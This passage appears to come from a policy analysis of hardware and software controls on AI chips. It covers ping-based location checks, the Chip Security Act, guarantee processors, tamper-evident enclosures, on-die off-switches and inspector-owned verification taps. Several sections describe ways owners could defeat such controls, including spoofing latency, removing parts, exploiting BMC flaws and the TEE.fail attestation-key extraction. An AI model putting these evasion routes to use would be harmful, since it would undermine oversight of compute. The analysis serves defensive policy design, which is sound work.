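The check locates a chip more precisely when the nearest landmark is closer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests that located a B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks. The tests located a V100, an older Nvidia chip whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away, to within 298 km. This precision would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but the check would miss a chip resold from an approved data center to another building in the same city.

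IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is less than the price of four of the servers in the Earthmade case. The estimate is old, and most of the expense might instead come from paying people to find out why a chip has not responded. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), such a system would need a firmware update from the chip maker and landmarks in or near the main data-center hubs.

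According to the same paper, a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100, so a chip sold years ago has the necessary parts. But this result doesn't show how well the method would work across hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them held by people trying to defeat it.

Nvidia has since built its own version. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the software estimates a chip's position from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia planned to make it optional and release it first for Blackwell chips, and was looking into supporting the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, still offers no attestation for the H100.

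The most direct comparison of methods for checking a chip's location comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. In September 2026, it published a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of what location checks can and cannot do for export controls. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, timed pings and physical inspections were the best methods, and pings were the more cost-effective of the two. CSET thinks the most effective system would probably use pings backed up by a small number of inspections.

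### What silence means

A smuggler has no reason to let a chip in Shenzhen respond to a landmark server, so most smuggled chips would not respond. But honest owners' chips may also fail to respond because their servers are still in boxes, out for repair, disconnected, or running on closed networks.

In a hypothetical register of 100,000 accelerators, smugglers have diverted 1%, and none of those 1,000 chips respond to location checks. Of the other 99,000, 5% (4,950) don't respond for innocent reasons. The verifier then has 5,950 unresponsive chips, of which about 17% have been diverted.

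No court would convict an owner because a chip went silent, since five out of six silent chips belong to owners who have done nothing wrong. But silence is a very good lead for an inspector. An inspector who picks ten chips at random from the whole register and goes looking for them has about a 10% chance of finding that at least one has been diverted. Picking the ten from the silent chips instead raises that chance to about 84%. Each visit is then about 17 times as likely to uncover a diversion, and it can establish whether the chip was diverted, which the pings alone can't.

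The result depends heavily on how often honest chips fall silent:

| Honest chips that are silent | Number silent for innocent reasons | Share of all silent chips that smugglers diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 495 | 67% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 17% |
| 20% | 19,800 | 5% |

Getting honest owners to respond reliably may therefore help more than using a more precise clock. A verifier could let owners register in advance why a chip won't respond, such as a repair or a construction delay. Smugglers would do this too, but they would have to file a false statement with an address that an inspector could visit.

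The pattern of missing responses can also help distinguish smuggling from repairs. Repairs take a few servers offline at a time, while a smuggler tends to move a whole order. If 480 of a buyer's 500 servers stop responding in the same week and don't resume, repairs are an unlikely explanation. A cut cable could also be the cause, but that outage would usually last days, not months. IAPS also suggests watching for changes in a chip's usual response delay. If the delay has been 3 milliseconds since spring and is now 60, the chip may have moved, or the data center may have changed its internet provider.

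### Who would be deterred?

A data-center owner tempted to sell a few racks on the side has the most to fear from a location check, because the owner has a known address, wants more chips next year, and can't easily explain where missing servers have gone. Suppose a legitimate owner in Malaysia sells 25 servers to a broker at a 20% markup on Earthmade's price, for a profit of about $1.4 million. If discovery would cut off the owner's supply of Nvidia chips and cost its business $20 million (an invented figure), a 7% chance of discovery is enough to make the sale a bad idea. If a regulator visited one in five sites where servers stopped responding without explanation, the chance of discovery would be comfortably above 7%.

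A front company is harder to deter because it expects to disappear. If a supplier allows 60 days for a chip's first reply to a location check, then stops selling to any buyer whose chips haven't replied, a front company that orders 27 servers on the first day and again every 30 days gets two or three shipments before it is cut off. It makes a profit of about $1.5 million on each shipment.

The supplier could do better by refusing a second order until the first chips have passed a location check. Each shell company could then divert only one shipment, and the smuggler would have to get a new company through the supplier's customer checks every time. A patient smuggler could still run the first 27 servers honestly, rent them out, and divert a much larger second order. To prevent that, the supplier would have to limit how quickly orders grow, which honest start-ups that need chips quickly would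 resent.

A chip's failure to answer a location check could also support penalties that don't require a conviction. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open at the time. A listing hurts a company with a business to protect more than it hurts a shell company, which can largely avoid the restrictions by changing its name.

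A location check would hardly affect an end user in China. The user's technicians can delete the software or block the landmark servers, and the chip will compute as before. The check would then provide only weak evidence of smuggling, since a chip that does not respond could be anywhere.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia already asks some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, but it can stop asking. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal condition of export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a companion bill in the House six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

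The bill does not insist on pings. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement for the original text, gives four ways to comply:

- **Inspection:** periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- **Certification:** periodic statements by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for. The company must keep continuous and secure control of them.
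- **Ping:** location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other mechanisms** that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

Another 2025 amendment that the House Rules Committee published would require the mechanism before a company exports a chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. License holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had ended up in the wrong place.

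Certification makes sense for a large American cloud company, which has much to lose from a false statement. Inspection suits sites with no outside connection. But if exporters may choose among the options, smugglers will look for the easiest one. A buyer who expects unanswered location checks to draw attention would prefer an annual audit by a friendly auditor. The bill's value against smugglers therefore depends on who picks the method and whether auditors must test the accelerators' own keys or may just read labels.

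*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes two phases. Location checks would become mandatory within 180 days. Meanwhile, the Commerce and Defense departments would study further measures, such as tamper protection or ways to throttle a chip, and could require them within two years if they judged them appropriate.

That second phase worries people who fear a remote off-switch. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds by quoting a provision that the Act may not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing (limits on where a chip will run). The provision does not ban these features, so a chip maker could still add them by choice.

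The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress passes nearly every year. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved its own version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

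Reports differ on whether the Chip Security Act is already in the Senate's version of the defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) said in November that it was. Infobae, an Argentine news site, described it as one of three chip bills the Senate was still considering including. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that legislators were circulating revised wording, so the 2025 options may not survive intact. By then, the leaders of both parties in the House had backed adding some chip restrictions to the final text.

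Congress had still not decided on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI. He gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. His estimate covers the pending measures as a group rather than the Chip Security Act in particular, and he wants tighter rules.

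### The dispute over the bill

Supporters say the government does not know where the most important chips go once they leave the country. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), presents location checks as an additional layer of accountability. IAPS adds the commercial argument that the government would have less need to ban or license sales to whole countries if it could find individual smuggled chips.

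Nvidia disputes that chip diversion is much of a problem. In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Lava found them through an Nvidia monitoring program that outsiders can often reach, but it could not tell where the chips physically were. An Nvidia spokesperson responded by telling Tom's Hardware that, based on recent court cases, diversion was "a drop in the bucket", at less than half of one percent (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

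Half a percent is still a lot of chips. The spokesperson also mentioned tens of millions of GPUs in approved countries, and half a percent of 20 million is 100,000. That is the same order of magnitude as CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Court cases also cover only the smugglers who were caught. Nvidia may still be right that smuggled chips are a small part of China's total computing power, even if there are many of them.

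The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that of course they could do it, but had never put this in writing, according to Infobae, which relayed the interview. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

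Supporters have firmer evidence than a private conversation, such as the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software. Reuters also reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of AI chips across its data centers. But Google was checking its own machines, so it had no reason to fake their locations. The association's position is weak if it means that the method can't work, but stronger if it means that nobody has tested the method at scale against owners who cheat.

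**Spoofing.** The CSIS analysis warns that attackers might compromise the protected part of the chip that does the signing, or send false signals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* acknowledges that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would take much more research, but argues that a large data center would have to spoof many thousands of chips. In C + pL > G, this argument concerns c, the cost per server, and it holds as long as every chip needs its own attack.

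IAPS notes that "dark fiber", cable leased for exclusive use, avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. A verifier that calculates distances from typical internet delays would therefore place a chip on such a line nearer than it is. Using the physical limit of 100 km per millisecond of round trip removes most of this error but enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. IAPS still expects the check to deter most adversaries from trying to spoof, and thinks that adding a central register of chips would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state groups.

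Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighboring systems keep checking that they can reach one another. The verifier learns only that the systems are still together, not where they are. To avoid detection, a thief would have to move all of them together. The method would therefore catch someone selling off a few racks but miss a smuggler who ships the entire order, as several of the recent defendants allegedly did.

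**Air-gapped sites.** Some owners, such as armed forces, keep their machines off the internet, so the machines can't answer a landmark. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill lets these owners use periodic on-site audits instead. This is reasonable for honest owners, but a buyer who smuggles chips could claim to run a closed network in order to be checked occasionally rather than continuously. A regulator could ask for more frequent audits from such buyers, ideally with a portable landmark that inspectors bring on site and connect directly to the servers.

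**Security and trust.** Critics fear that a tool for finding chips could be used to spy on their owners. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about backdoors, which Nvidia denies building. AI Frontiers cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access that few people wanted to buy. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade body ITI says that allies increasingly doubt the security of American technology. ITI calls those doubts unfounded but worries that the bill would add to them, especially because one version mentions "workload verification methods", which might require companies to report what their customers compute.

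CAIS Action Fund replies that modern GPUs already attest to their state, that Nvidia sells this as a security feature, and that a software update would add no new hardware vulnerabilities. But new software can still have flaws, and a regular connection to a foreign server reveals at least that a chip is switched on and roughly where it is. A timed ping doesn't need to carry customer data, though, so the privacy objection is much stronger against workload checks than against location checks. Limiting the bill to location checks would address a good part of ITI's complaint but would do little to reassure Beijing.

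### From locating chips to licensing them

If the Act passed in its present form, the government could learn that a chip had gone missing but could not stop it from working. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting.

Unlike a location check, this would reduce G for the buyer in China, but only if the accelerator itself refuses to run without a license. If the check applies only when a chip joins an outside network, the buyer can keep the cluster offline and train models on it. If the check is in software on the host CPU, the buyer can delete it, as with the ping.

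The requirement would therefore have to be in the accelerator's own firmware, with protection against reinstalling an older version. Nvidia could ship new chips with this firmware. Owners of chips already abroad would have to install the update themselves, and a buyer of smuggled chips would have good reason not to.

Errors also do much more harm if silent chips are made to stop working. In the invented register, a rule that withheld a license from every silent chip would stop the 1,000 that smugglers had diverted and 4,950 that honest owners were entitled to use. Some of the honest owners' chips would be in boxes or under repair, so stopping them would do no harm. Others would be on closed networks or behind a broken link, possibly in a hospital or halfway through a training run. A regulator could allow a grace period of, say, 90 days and issue licenses by hand to sites that pass an inspection,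 but smugglers' customers could also use their chips during those 90 days and would have a reason to bribe inspectors.

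## Can they constrain a data-center owner who means to cheat?

An owner who means to cheat may not need to move any chips. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that declares 80% of its own data center's computing power as inference (running finished models for users) and 20% as training, while using all of it for one large training run. A location check would correctly report every chip at its approved address.

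A data-center owner who means to cheat has usually bought the servers lawfully, and the regulator knows about most of them. The owner also controls the building, its power and its network, and has administrator rights on every machine. Unlike a cloud's customers, the owner can physically reach the controls, and can keep inspectors out between visits. O'Gara and colleagues point out that work on chip security has mostly aimed to protect users' secrets from attackers, whereas here the user may be the attacker.

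### How a control fails in its owner's hands

The owner can leave machines off the list, remove the added part, feed false inputs to a part that works as designed, or compromise the part's firmware.

| Failure | What the verifier receives | What could reveal it | Who has to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted machines | Nothing | Sales records, electricity use, a visit to the right building | Buyers and site staff |
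| Removed part | Silence, or reports from a part that now sits elsewhere | A missing message, a broken seal | Technicians at every altered server |
| False inputs | Valid signatures on wrong readings | A second measurement that the owner cannot also falsify | A few engineers, plus technicians if the inputs are physical |
| Compromised firmware | Whatever the owner chooses | Attestation, if its keys are still secret | A few engineers |

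A company that fears whistleblowers would look first at the methods that need the fewest people. Removing a part from 1,250 servers takes technicians, spare parts and an explanation for other staff who notice the work. A firmware flaw may take months to find, but a handful of engineers could then use it on every server, so the fixed cost F is high and the cost per server c is close to zero.

Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent measurements, because a cheater would then have to make all of them fit the same false account. This works well against an owner who claims that busy machines are idle, since the power meter would show high consumption. It is less effective against the 80/20 lie because accelerators can draw a lot of power for both inference and training, so the meter reading may be consistent with either.

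### The security record in 2025

A control in the BMC is only as trustworthy as the BMC's own software. In March 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, that let an attacker bypass the login remotely (*A Historic First*). SecurityWeek reported that the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. An attacker could take over the machine, change its firmware or damage its motherboard. AMI released patches the same month. On 25 June, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), made it the first BMC flaw in its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

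On an ordinary server, the owner already has the BMC's password and gains nothing by bypassing the login. But a BMC that reports to a regulator would have to withhold some rights from the owner, who could use a flaw like this one to get them back. The owner could also simply not install the patch, unless the regulator required a minimum firmware version. If an inspector noticed the altered firmware, the owner could blame an unknown hacker, and CISA's notice would make that excuse more believable.

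The attacks on attestation that followed in the autumn are more serious for governance. They target trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that are meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator and to produce signed proof of what is running. On 28 October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device placed between the processor and its memory. They built the device from cheap off-the-shelf electronics, according to SC Media.

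In the TEE.fail attack, researchers say they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). They showed that someone with such keys could compromise Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protections. WireTap and Battering RAM, disclosed a few weeks earlier, worked only on older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes. The researchers forged an Intel attestation containing nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

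According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, and neither intends to issue a fix. Nvidia's position was similar before the attack. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

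That choice is defensible for a product that protects a cloud's customers, who can rely on the cloud to guard its building, but it is a poor basis for policing the cloud itself. The researchers took their keys from Intel and AMD processors, so the result does not show that an owner can copy the key fused into an accelerator, which a location check relies on. But it weakens the signed software logs that firms such as EQTY Lab produce, because these depend partly on keys in the CPU.

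Petrie and Aarne thought such logs might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. TEE.fail suggests that the effort need not be major. At 15 minutes per server, 1,250 servers would take one person about eight working weeks, plus the time needed to open and reassemble them.

### A guarantee processor and an interlock

Petrie and Aarne's main proposal relies much less on the host CPU. A separate guarantee processor, with its own keys and a reliable clock, would check what the accelerators do. It could replace the BMC or the network card.

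The BMC is easier to replace, but only the network card handles the traffic between servers. Large cloud companies already manage and encrypt that traffic with their own hardware and protocols, and switching would be costly.

The processor would not have to be very fast. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of what the chip does. If it repeated one operation in 192, chosen at random, it would have about a 96% chance of checking at least one of 600 misreported operations. They roughly estimate that an accelerator performs ten operations a second, so it would perform 600 in a minute. The check works only if the processor receives the true inputs and results. It would read them from the accelerator's memory, and a sophisticated owner may be able to fake those reads.

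An interlock makes faking harder because the data must physically pass through it. If the interlock is in the network card, the owner cannot easily show it one set of traffic while the servers exchange another. It can also control which machines work together:

1. The operator declares which machines will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the machines on its list, and receives their public keys.
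3. It creates a temporary key for its outgoing traffic and sends this key, encrypted, only to the approved machines.
4. Any other machine that receives the traffic cannot read it.

An owner who had declared 20% of the facility for training would have to ask permission to connect the other 80% to the same job. The request would reveal a cluster five times as large as the declared one, though it would not prove that the job was training.

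The owner might instead divide one long training run into several shorter ones and declare them unrelated. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose a running count of operations. Each interlock keeps a list of every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data, with the number of operations each has performed, and sends the list along with the data. The next interlock adds any new accelerators to its own list and keeps the higher number for those already on it, so it does not count the same work twice. A list covering a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes.

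Outside data could hide the result of an earlier run, so an auditor would have to vouch for it, or the interlock would have to delay it. In Petrie and Aarne's example, each run may use up to 10^26 operations, and a result must wait three months before another run can build on it. Reaching 10^27 operations would then take at least 30 months. Counting operations this way would also help with training methods that rarely exchange data, because the count depends on where the data came from, not on how often it moves.

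By one estimate, encrypting the traffic between an H100 and the wider network would take computing resources equal to about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, compared with about 3% for all its NVLink traffic and about 11% for all its memory traffic. Encryption would therefore take the least computing at the network card. However, Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance would suffer if a guarantee processor handled everything entering and leaving the chip.

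### The enclosure, its heat and its repairs

An owner could still open the server and connect the accelerators by another route, or swap the card. The enclosure is meant to reveal or prevent this. Enclosing the host CPU and its memory too would make attacks like TEE.fail harder, because the attacker would have to get through the enclosure to reach the memory.

Manufacturers already sell sealed processors for banks and others who need to protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest American security rating for such equipment. They say nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

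Heat is an obstacle to using the same approach for AI. A B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the 72 in an NVL72 rack could give off about 86 kilowatts. Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the enclosure wall. It could run between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well, or it could surround both, with openings for air or liquid. Metal foam could let air through without giving a tool a straight path inside. A liquid-cooled enclosure could keep its own coolant in a closed loop and pass the heat to the building's coolant at the wall.

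Repairs may be a bigger problem than heat. Meta's record from training Llama 3 implies at most one hardware fault per accelerator every six and a half years, or about 11 a year in a 72-accelerator rack. If one fault in five required someone to open the enclosure, each rack would need about two openings a year. A data center with 10,000 accelerators would need about 300 a year, and each opening would be a chance to tamper unless an inspector attended or the staff followed a procedure that left reliable evidence.

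The owner could instead keep the enclosure sealed and tolerate dead accelerators. A rack that could work with 64 of its 72 accelerators would last about three and a half years at the same rate of serious faults, and would lose roughly 5% of its computing power on average over that time. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. Dead chips alone might therefore use up the whole 5% that developers would accept under regulation. Some layouts would tolerate failures less well than the NVL72. In Google's grids of accelerators, for example, one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

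A tamper-evident enclosure would be simpler to build than one that destroys the accelerator. It could use seals and cameras like those that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so on most of a data center's servers without leaving a trace would be much harder. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Most data centers already have cameras, but the owner controls them, so the regulator would need a way to trust the footage.

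Petrie and Aarne think that a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready for use within one to three years, after 2 to 10 person-years of work. Their estimates for all the parts, including the guarantee processor and the software that checks workloads, add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. They put the budget at $10 million to $100 million. Even $100 million would buy only about 350 servers at the price Earthmade paid.

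Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than getting the parts to work together on current servers and getting the companies that run those servers to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. The existing prototype they mention measures power but does not control the data path. In April 2026 Ansari still rated guarantee processors as needing research and development, his category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

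### What a network interlock misses

NVLink traffic bypasses any control in the network card, including an interlock. The host CPU can also send instructions to the accelerators without using the card, so the owner may be able to run undeclared work inside a single server or rack.

How much work that could be depends on the machine. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, a server with eight H100s could perform about 5 × 10^22 8-bit operations, and a GB200 NVL72 rack about 10^24. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A single rack would need about two and a half years to perform that many, so an interlock between racks could still prevent a large training run from finishing quickly.

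Smaller jobs can also matter. According to Ansari, fine-tuning, or further training to adapt a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. One rack could therefore, within about three months, fine-tune a model that had taken 10^26 operations to train. An owner could also run a forbidden model for users, with one copy per rack and little communication between racks.

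An enclosure around the whole rack would narrow the gap if everything entering or leaving had to pass through the interlock. The guarantee processor could then log when a model entered the rack and how much data came out. It still might not be able to distinguish fine-tuning the model from just running it. A network interlock is therefore much better suited to enforcing a rule about very large training runs than one about what anyone may do with a finished model.

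### Putting the control on the die

James Petrie, who co-wrote the retrofit proposal, also designed the security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which need regular permission to keep working. When the chip starts, each of the thousands of blocks on its die has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority returns a signed license for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When the allowance is zero, the block stops a small but essential part of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or directs data.

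The blocks need only the authority's public key, so the main design has no secret on the chip for an owner to steal. The owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If an attack defeated each block with 99.9% probability, independently of the others, and the owner had to defeat 5,000 blocks, it would succeed on fewer than 1% of chips. A design flaw shared by all the blocks could defeat them together, which is why Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip.

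The main adversary he has in mind is a secret project with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He considers it a more ambitious goal to resist a state that openly attacks its own chips.

Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attacks that exploit power use or voltage. But even if each block were five times as large, all 10,000 would take up only about 2.5% of the chip. His objection is therefore more about how hard the blocks are to design and test than about how much space they need.

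The off-switch has other weaknesses. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each one. A faulty block could stop legitimate work. Sites that keep their machines off the internet would have to send out about 10 kilobytes for the license requests, which might worry owners with secrets to protect. According to Ansari, neither the off-switch nor the guarantee processor has a working prototype. Like any control built into new chips, the off-switch would also face years of delay.

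Most importantly, this off-switch controls only whether a chip may run, so the owner who told the 80/20 lie would have valid licenses for every accelerator and could use all the chips for training until someone noticed. The regulator could then refuse to renew the licenses and stop the whole facility within days. Most controls do not change L, but this one would, because the regulator could impose the penalty without going to court or needing a chip maker's help. The regulator would still need other evidence to know when to use it.

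### A listed company that fears prosecution

A publicly traded company has known premises, named directors and thousands of employees. Suppose one could gain $300 million (G) by secretly training on 1,250 servers. Beating the controls would cost it $8 million (C), and discovery would cost it $2 billion (L) in fines and lost business. By the condition C + pL > G, a chance of discovery (p) above 14.6% should deter it.

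The controls can raise a cheating company's risk of exposure by increasing the number of people who have to know about the scheme. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, the risk is 5% with five people and 33% with 40, which is more than enough to deter the company. A control that a few engineers can defeat through firmware may leave the risk near 5%. An enclosure that technicians have to open on 1,250 servers could push it toward 33%, even if each one is fairly easy to open.

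Inspections would increase the company's risk of being caught unless the tampering was invisible. They would push the company towards altering only a few servers that it could report as lost, which would limit it to small jobs.

Stored logs would make the decision to cheat harder still. Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators periodically improve the software that recognizes forbidden work and run it again on old logs. A company that fooled one version could still be caught by a later one. Directors who personally risk prison may be more cautious than one would expect from the company's $300 million.

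A network interlock in a tamper-evident enclosure could therefore deter such a company from large undeclared training runs, even if the company thought it could break the control, provided that inspectors visit and prosecutors act. Today's BMCs and CPU-signed logs offer much less. They may catch careless cheating, but a company that forged its attestations would look more compliant to the regulator than an honest one with a few broken servers.

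### A clandestine operator with little to lose

The secret $1 billion project in Petrie's threat model has no share price or customers to protect, and its staff may be out of reach of the courts. Ten thousand H100s would cost it about $350 million at Earthmade's price. That leaves $650 million for buildings, electricity and defeating the controls.

If replacing an unbound part costs $5,000 per server, as in the smuggling example, the project would spend about $6 million on all 1,250 servers, less than 1% of its budget. The regulator would learn of the replacements only if the servers were on a list or a missing message led to an investigation. Genuine parts left running elsewhere could give the regulator false assurance.

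An enclosure that destroys the accelerator when someone tampers with it would make cheating more expensive. If 30% of attempts failed, the project would have to buy about 4,300 extra accelerators for roughly $150 million, which it could afford. If 90% failed, it would need 90,000 extra, costing about $3.2 billion, more than its budget allows. Nobody has published the tests that would show which failure rate is more realistic. Whether the project could afford to cheat also depends on the enclosure's size, because an attacker who can open a sealed rack gets 72 accelerators at once.

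The embedded off-switch is better suited to deterring this operator. A project that had never registered its chips could not ask for licenses without revealing the chips, and it would have to attack each chip separately unless it found a shared flaw or stole the signing key. The chips would be of little use even if no regulator ever found the building, so deterrence would depend much less on p and L.

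But the project would compare the cost of beating any control with the price of chips without it. If an unlocked older accelerator costs $35,000, spending $100,000 to unlock a new one makes sense only if the new one is about four times as useful. Retrofits have the same limit, since the project could buy accelerators before anyone retrofitted them. As long as enough uncontrolled chips remain on sale, a better lock on new chips would mostly lead the project to buy the uncontrolled ones instead.

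## Can devices owned by inspectors hold a rival state to an agreement?

This section considers a state that has signed an agreement to limit AI development, runs data centers on its own territory, and would break the rules only if it expected nobody to notice. It has its own laboratories and more money than any secret company project. Its regulators and courts won't punish it, so the other parties have to find any violation themselves.

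Some researchers propose that inspectors bring simple devices of their own and place them around the accelerators, rather than rely only on the accelerators' reports. American inspectors would have good reason to doubt a Chinese chip that certified its own compliance, and vice versa.

### Evidence from inside and outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe how accelerators could supply the evidence if they were secure enough. Firmware that the owner cannot replace would sign a certificate for every job, identifying the job's code, data and model. No other technical method would give such a complete view of what a chip does. But TEE.fail was one of many such cases. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but a flaw in the silicon remains for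 the life of the chip.

Devices outside the chip should be easier to secure because their designers don't have to trade security for speed. However, inspectors using such devices have to infer what a chip is doing from its traffic or power draw. Baker and colleagues therefore think the devices suit agreements that can tolerate a little undeclared computing. That tolerance may shrink, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing.

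### One request, from tap to audit

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) develops an off-chip design in detail. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the paper a working draft of his current best idea and says he makes firm assertions so that experts will correct them.

Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the host, meaning the state whose data centers are under inspection, colludes with all its companies to cheat, and the verifier's government colludes with its own companies to steal the host's models and data. The agreement might allow only approved models and forbid uses such as fraud or helping someone build a biological weapon. Totals, such as the number of operations used in training, are little help in checking whether a host obeys rules like these, so he wants evidence that identifies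 each job.

His example follows a single request to a model. The model runs on a pod, a group of up to a few hundred accelerators whose only connection to the outside is a link with the verifier's tap on it. The tap works continuously:

1. It copies everything that crosses the link. The request and the answer are mixed in with file transfers and other users' traffic.
2. It computes a hash of each batch of data without interpreting the contents.
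3. It sends the hashes out over a fiber that splits, so that the host and the verifier receive the same signal. Both store the hashes and note when they arrived.
4. The host computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The host keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.

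The hashes commit the host to one version of events without revealing the traffic itself, which stays in the host's building.

Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The host must bring the matching traffic into an auditing room inside its own data center. Computers belonging to the host, the verifier and a third party each reassemble the request and answer, check them against the hashes, and run the model again on the same input. They then check whether the agreement allowed the model and its use. If the computers agree, both sides receive a very short result, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

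A host that can't produce traffic matching a hash fails the test. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the host may have lied about the job, or someone may have recorded a setting wrongly, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the computers disagree, and no result leaves the room until they have. A cheating host could delay the finding by making its own computer disagree whenever a sample looks bad. But the verifier would notice the disagreements, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how many they will tolerate.

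### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Cankaya claims that his design needs no digital chip that both sides trust. Arms control researchers have worked for three decades on building mutually trusted electronics, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only for extremely simple tasks. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

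In his design, each side trusts only its own processors. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical components with no digital logic. For example, one kind of splitter consists of glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The tap, for example, belongs to the verifier but handles the host's secrets, so the host has to be sure that only hashes leave it. The host can check the hashes, but a malicious tap might hide a message in the timing or color of its light. The host's equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity, turns it back into light, and sends it on at a time the host chooses. The host could alter the hashes in the process, so another splitter returns a copy to the tap for comparison.

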